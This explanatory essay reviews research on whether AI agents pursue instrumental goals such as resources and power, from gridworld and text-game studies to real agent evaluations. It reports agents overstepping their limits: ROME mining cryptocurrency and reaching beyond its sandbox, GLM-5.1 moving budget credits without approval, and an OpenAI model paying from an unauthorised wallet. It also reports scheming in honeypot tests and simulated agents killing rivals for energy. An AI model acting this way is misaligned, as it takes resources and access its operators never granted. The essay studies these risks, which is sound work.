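Harvest is a gridworld that researchers use to study shared resources. Its apples are closer to an ordinary resource than grid space is, because space can be scarce but agents can't use it up. Each agent earns 1 point for every apple it collects. Apples grow back, but agents that pick too many can exhaust the field. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while.

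*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes three stages that earlier researchers found in this game. The agents first explore, then pick so many apples that everyone's income collapses, and finally learn to remove one another with the beam instead of picking less. With fewer agents active, the field recovers and those left can keep harvesting.

Apples are part of the final goal here, so picking them is no evidence of an instrumental goal. Using the beam is better evidence, because removing a rival helps an agent only by leaving it more apples. The early overharvesting is a failure of planning, since the agents destroy their own future supply. Because every agent wants apples, the game can't show whether agents with unrelated goals would come into conflict.

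Different preferences can keep agents from depleting a shared resource. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents that valued others' rewards and fairness collected apples at a nearly constant rate throughout the game. Two comparison groups, including ordinary self-interested learners, had left hardly any apples by the end.

Changing how agents learn can also reduce conflict and resource depletion without changing their rewards. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) reports experiments on a grid whose tiles need time to recover after each harvest. Each agent earned a reward only for what it collected itself, but on average over 30 runs, agents that learned whom to trust had fewer damaging clashes and left more resources on the map than those that didn't.

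A test of the full prediction would give agents unrelated goals and materials they can store, spend and trade. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) introduces a world with most of what this test needs. Agents there gather food, wood, stone and ore, and can trade them on request. Only a miner can make pickaxes, so a warrior who wants a diamond sword has to ask a miner for the diamond. Researchers could give these agents unrelated goals and record which ones stockpile ore, trade it, or keep others away from the mine.

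## What language-model agents do

Developers train a language model to predict text from a large collection of human writing, and then train it to follow instructions. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop in which it reads about its situation, runs a command or uses another tool, and reads the result. The same agent can repair a website or balance a budget when asked, so researchers who want to compare agents with unrelated goals no longer have to train each one separately.

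These agents can show whether trained systems gather money, computing power or access that nobody asked them to gather. It is harder to find out why they do it. If an agent moves money into its own account, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Planning: the money would help with the task.
- Imitation: the agent learned from stories and reports in which people in similar situations take money.
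- Following the prompt: the wording suggested that taking money was expected.

The explanations overlap, since an agent may plan by imitating people who plan, but they predict different behaviour. A planning agent should stop taking money when the money no longer helps with its task, even if the prompt's wording stays the same. An agent that follows hints in the prompt should change its behaviour when the wording changes, even if the money is just as useful. An agent that came to value money for its own sake during training, as the keys-and-chests agent may have come to value keys, should take it even when it is useless.

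### Power in text games

Pan and colleagues introduced an early test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses among listed actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe its measure of power, which is the average over several playthroughs of

E(physical energy) + E(money) + E(well-being) + E(social influence).

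Each term sums one kind of influence across all the scenes in a playthrough. The well-being term, for example, covers the player's effects on how well other characters fare. Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games and scaled the results so that an agent choosing at random scores 100 for power.

| Agent | Share of possible points | Power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
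| Trained to earn points | 29.7% | 164 | 151 |
| Trained to earn points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7% | 106 | 113 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 101 | 103 |

The agent trained only to earn points gained far more power than the random one, and it also lied, stole and killed more often. Pan and colleagues designed the games to measure this trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. But the penalty for harm, which covered power-seeking, removed about 90% of the extra power and only about 7% of the agent's points, so most of that power was unnecessary for earning points. Steering the trained agent while it played reduced its power score to 96 but nearly halved its points.

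The measure also makes it hard to tell why an agent gained power. An agent that stays in a story longer has more chances to gain it, and a game's author may award points for getting rich, which would make money part of the final goal. The language model in the table was LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It earned barely more points than an agent choosing at random, so its low score for power can't be used to predict what a competent agent would do.

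### Energy in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a grid where they needed energy to live. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source added 50. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but gave the agents no goal.

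In one experiment, two agents started near each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and it could gain up to 20 more steps by killing the other immediately. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two of Google's Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

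The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. (Each of these percentages is a multiple of one sixth, so they may come from as few as six trials each.)

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the extra sentence didn't change how much energy an agent needed or how it could get that energy. The drop in aggression is explained at least as well by the model continuing whatever kind of story the prompt seems to begin, and the prompt also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

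These agents had no task, so energy couldn't be a means to one. In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect a treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the route crossed a poisoned area and the prompt warned that stepping on it meant the agent would "die soon". GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead despite the warning. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as putting survival before the task, but an agent that expects to die on the way also has no reason to think it will get the treasure.

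*Human Values Matter* (2026), which describes another simulation of agent communities, classifies taking energy to stay alive as self-preservation and only building up a surplus as power-seeking. By that standard, the attacks between starving agents were self-preservation. When Masumori and Ikegami gave a larger population two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had plenty, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

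### Written plans at different stages of training

InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models' written responses to scenarios, not their actions. Its 76 scenarios cover six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. It has no separate category or score for resource acquisition. Hacking a computer or copying itself could give a model more computing power, but a proposal to do either is only indirect evidence that it seeks resources.

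He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing finished models is a poor way to isolate its effect, because they can also differ in size, data and earlier training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead gave the same scenarios to 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it in three stages:

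1. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate example answers.
2. Preference training taught it to favour the better answer in a pair.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems.

GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and responses scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same responses.

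| Version | Instrumental responses | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 31.6% | 69.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,050 | 18.4% | 80.3% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall. But about 13 of the 21 percentage points between the first version and the peak came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak may also be partly due to chance, since the versions at steps 175 and 275 scored 34.2% and 38.2%, and the judges agreed on just over half the responses at step 200.

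The later fall is more convincing. Between the first version and the last, responses to 13 scenarios stopped being instrumental, and responses to only three became instrumental. The rate of instrumental responses also fell in the larger OLMo-3-32B-Think, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final version. Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between, so nobody knows whether the larger model had a similar peak.

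The fall is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always make a model more inclined to pursue instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct sums does little to encourage a model to acquire resources or deceive anyone. The fall may instead reflect a change in how later versions write their answers. The researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a version that reasoned for longer might have run out of space before proposing anything instrumental.

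The percentages also depend on how the scenarios are worded. One scenario asks the model to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". Every version of OLMo-3 was given the same wording, so the wording alone can't explain the changes between versions, but it makes 11.8% and 46.1% poor estimates of how often the model would do such things unprompted.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much wording affects the responses of Qwen3-30B Instruct, another open model, by adding a short ending to each scenario. When he used the ending to instruct the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, GPT-5.2 judged 81.7% of the responses instrumental. The figure was 2.8% when he instructed the model to be transparent and not to resist shutdown. This difference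 is more than twice that between OLMo-3's highest and lowest scores.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, a language-model agent that writes and runs code, actually took computing power during its training. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an intruder or a configuration error. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, so they compared the times with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

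One paper reports that a language-model agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent also gained unauthorised access beyond its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. No prompt included instructions to do either, and the agent's tasks didn't require them.

The researchers call these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but their account doesn't show instrumental planning. If the mining did nothing for the task, it wasn't a means of completing it. They report no reasoning by the agent about why it should mine, and no sign that it tried to spend coins or that mining increased its reward. The mining took computing power away from training.

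ROME could have run a mining program without any plan for the proceeds. Its training data included code from about a million public software projects, some of which probably contained mining programs, and an agent tries many actions during reinforcement learning, including useless ones. It is also possible that ROME had some other goal that money would serve, but this explanation is less simple. Either way, the incident shows that a trained agent can take a valuable resource without being asked. The researchers responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to ROME's training.

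### When taking credits helps with the task

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested planning more directly by changing whether a shortcut was useful. They gave ten models seven computer tasks of the kind an office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in two of them the shortcut provided resources:

- moving cloud-computing credits from another team's budget
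- using an account not assigned to the agent to get more time on graphics processors

Each model did eight versions of every task, three times each, for 1,680 runs. The researchers relied mainly on programs that checked the resulting files and records. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The four versions below are the most informative.

| Status of the shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
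|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | open | 4 of 210 |
| Permitted and useful | open | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | open | 1 of 210 |
| Forbidden but useful | blocked | 37 of 210 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence so far that usefulness affects whether agents take the shortcut. Agents were allowed to take it in both, but they almost never did when it wouldn't help. If agents took resources regardless of the task, the numbers in both rows would have been similar. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

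The comparison still doesn't rule out imitation, because people also tend to take shortcuts only when doing so helps, and a model could have learned this from them. But premise 4 depends more on whether an agent responds to usefulness than on how it came to do so.

In one version of the budget task, the official procedure left a team 500 credits short. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 moved exactly 500 credits from another team without the required approval and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1's behavior fits the four-premise argument, which implies that an agent with a limited goal and few scruples will take what it needs and then stop.

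The 86 cases were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of them, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Three tasks accounted for 73, and only one of these, the budget task, involved taking resources, so the overall rate of 5.1% is not a rate of resource acquisition.

Instructions mattered as well as incentives. In a follow-up on those three tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report obstacles, stating the relevant rule in the prompt, and giving the models an accepted way to report that they were stuck.

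In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app in June 2026. To test the app, it had to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have little real value. The model tried to get free tokens, failed, and then paid from a wallet it had no permission to use.

This is much better evidence of an instrumental goal than ROME's mining, because the tokens paid for a step in the assigned task. It resembles Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot robbing a bank, although the tokens were almost worthless. But it is a single incident, and nobody has reported whether the model would have left the wallet alone if there had been no fees.

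### Taking more than a task requires

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents take more than they need. Seven models managed a Linux computer, for a total of 2,800 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged actions that went beyond what each task required. Resource acquisition, which included hoarding and collecting unnecessary data, averaged 0.87%, and the rate for power-seeking of all kinds was 1.82%.

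Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of the 51 cases it flagged, though some of those 40 may have been mistakes by the agents rather than attempts to gain power. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6% after correction for the judge's errors, but it often guessed from the names of later tasks on its list what they involved and started them before they were assigned. The test could detect power-seeking despite the low rates. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek more privileges, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

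The argument also predicts a low rate of hoarding for short tasks with a clear end. The farmer who needs eight sacks has little use for a thousand units of grain, and these agents had at most 25 turns per task. Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, at 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. That could be because difficult tasks make extra resources more attractive, but a longer task also gives an agent more chances to do something unnecessary. Warning the agent that it would be shut down if it failed too many tests didn't increase power-seeking. The rate was 1.0% with this warning alone and 2.0% without it.

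Other recent tests found little unprompted pursuit of instrumental goals. In a study summarised by its co-author Jannes Elstner, agents in four realistic settings had chances to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue their own goals, including by acquiring resources. They almost never did, and the highest rate for any model was 3% in one setting. Prompts the researchers wrote to encourage agency could produce high rates of scheming, but prompts from real products rarely did.

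In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) placed similar opportunities in coding tasks at Google. Gemini models sometimes schemed when the prompt encouraged goal-directedness or gave them a hidden goal, but not otherwise. High rates in tests with such prompts are therefore better evidence of what a model can be led to do than of what it usually does. Anthropic also warns that the rates from its own searches for failures are only rough estimates, because the scenarios are often tailored to particular models.

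The UK's AI Security Institute tried to separate planning from other influences statistically. It varied twelve features of the environment and measured how each affected unsanctioned behaviour. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing instrumental goals such as survival or resources, and six were not. The two groups predicted the behaviour about equally well. More capable models tended to respond more strongly to a conflict between goals, but the overall importance of the strategic features did not change with capability.
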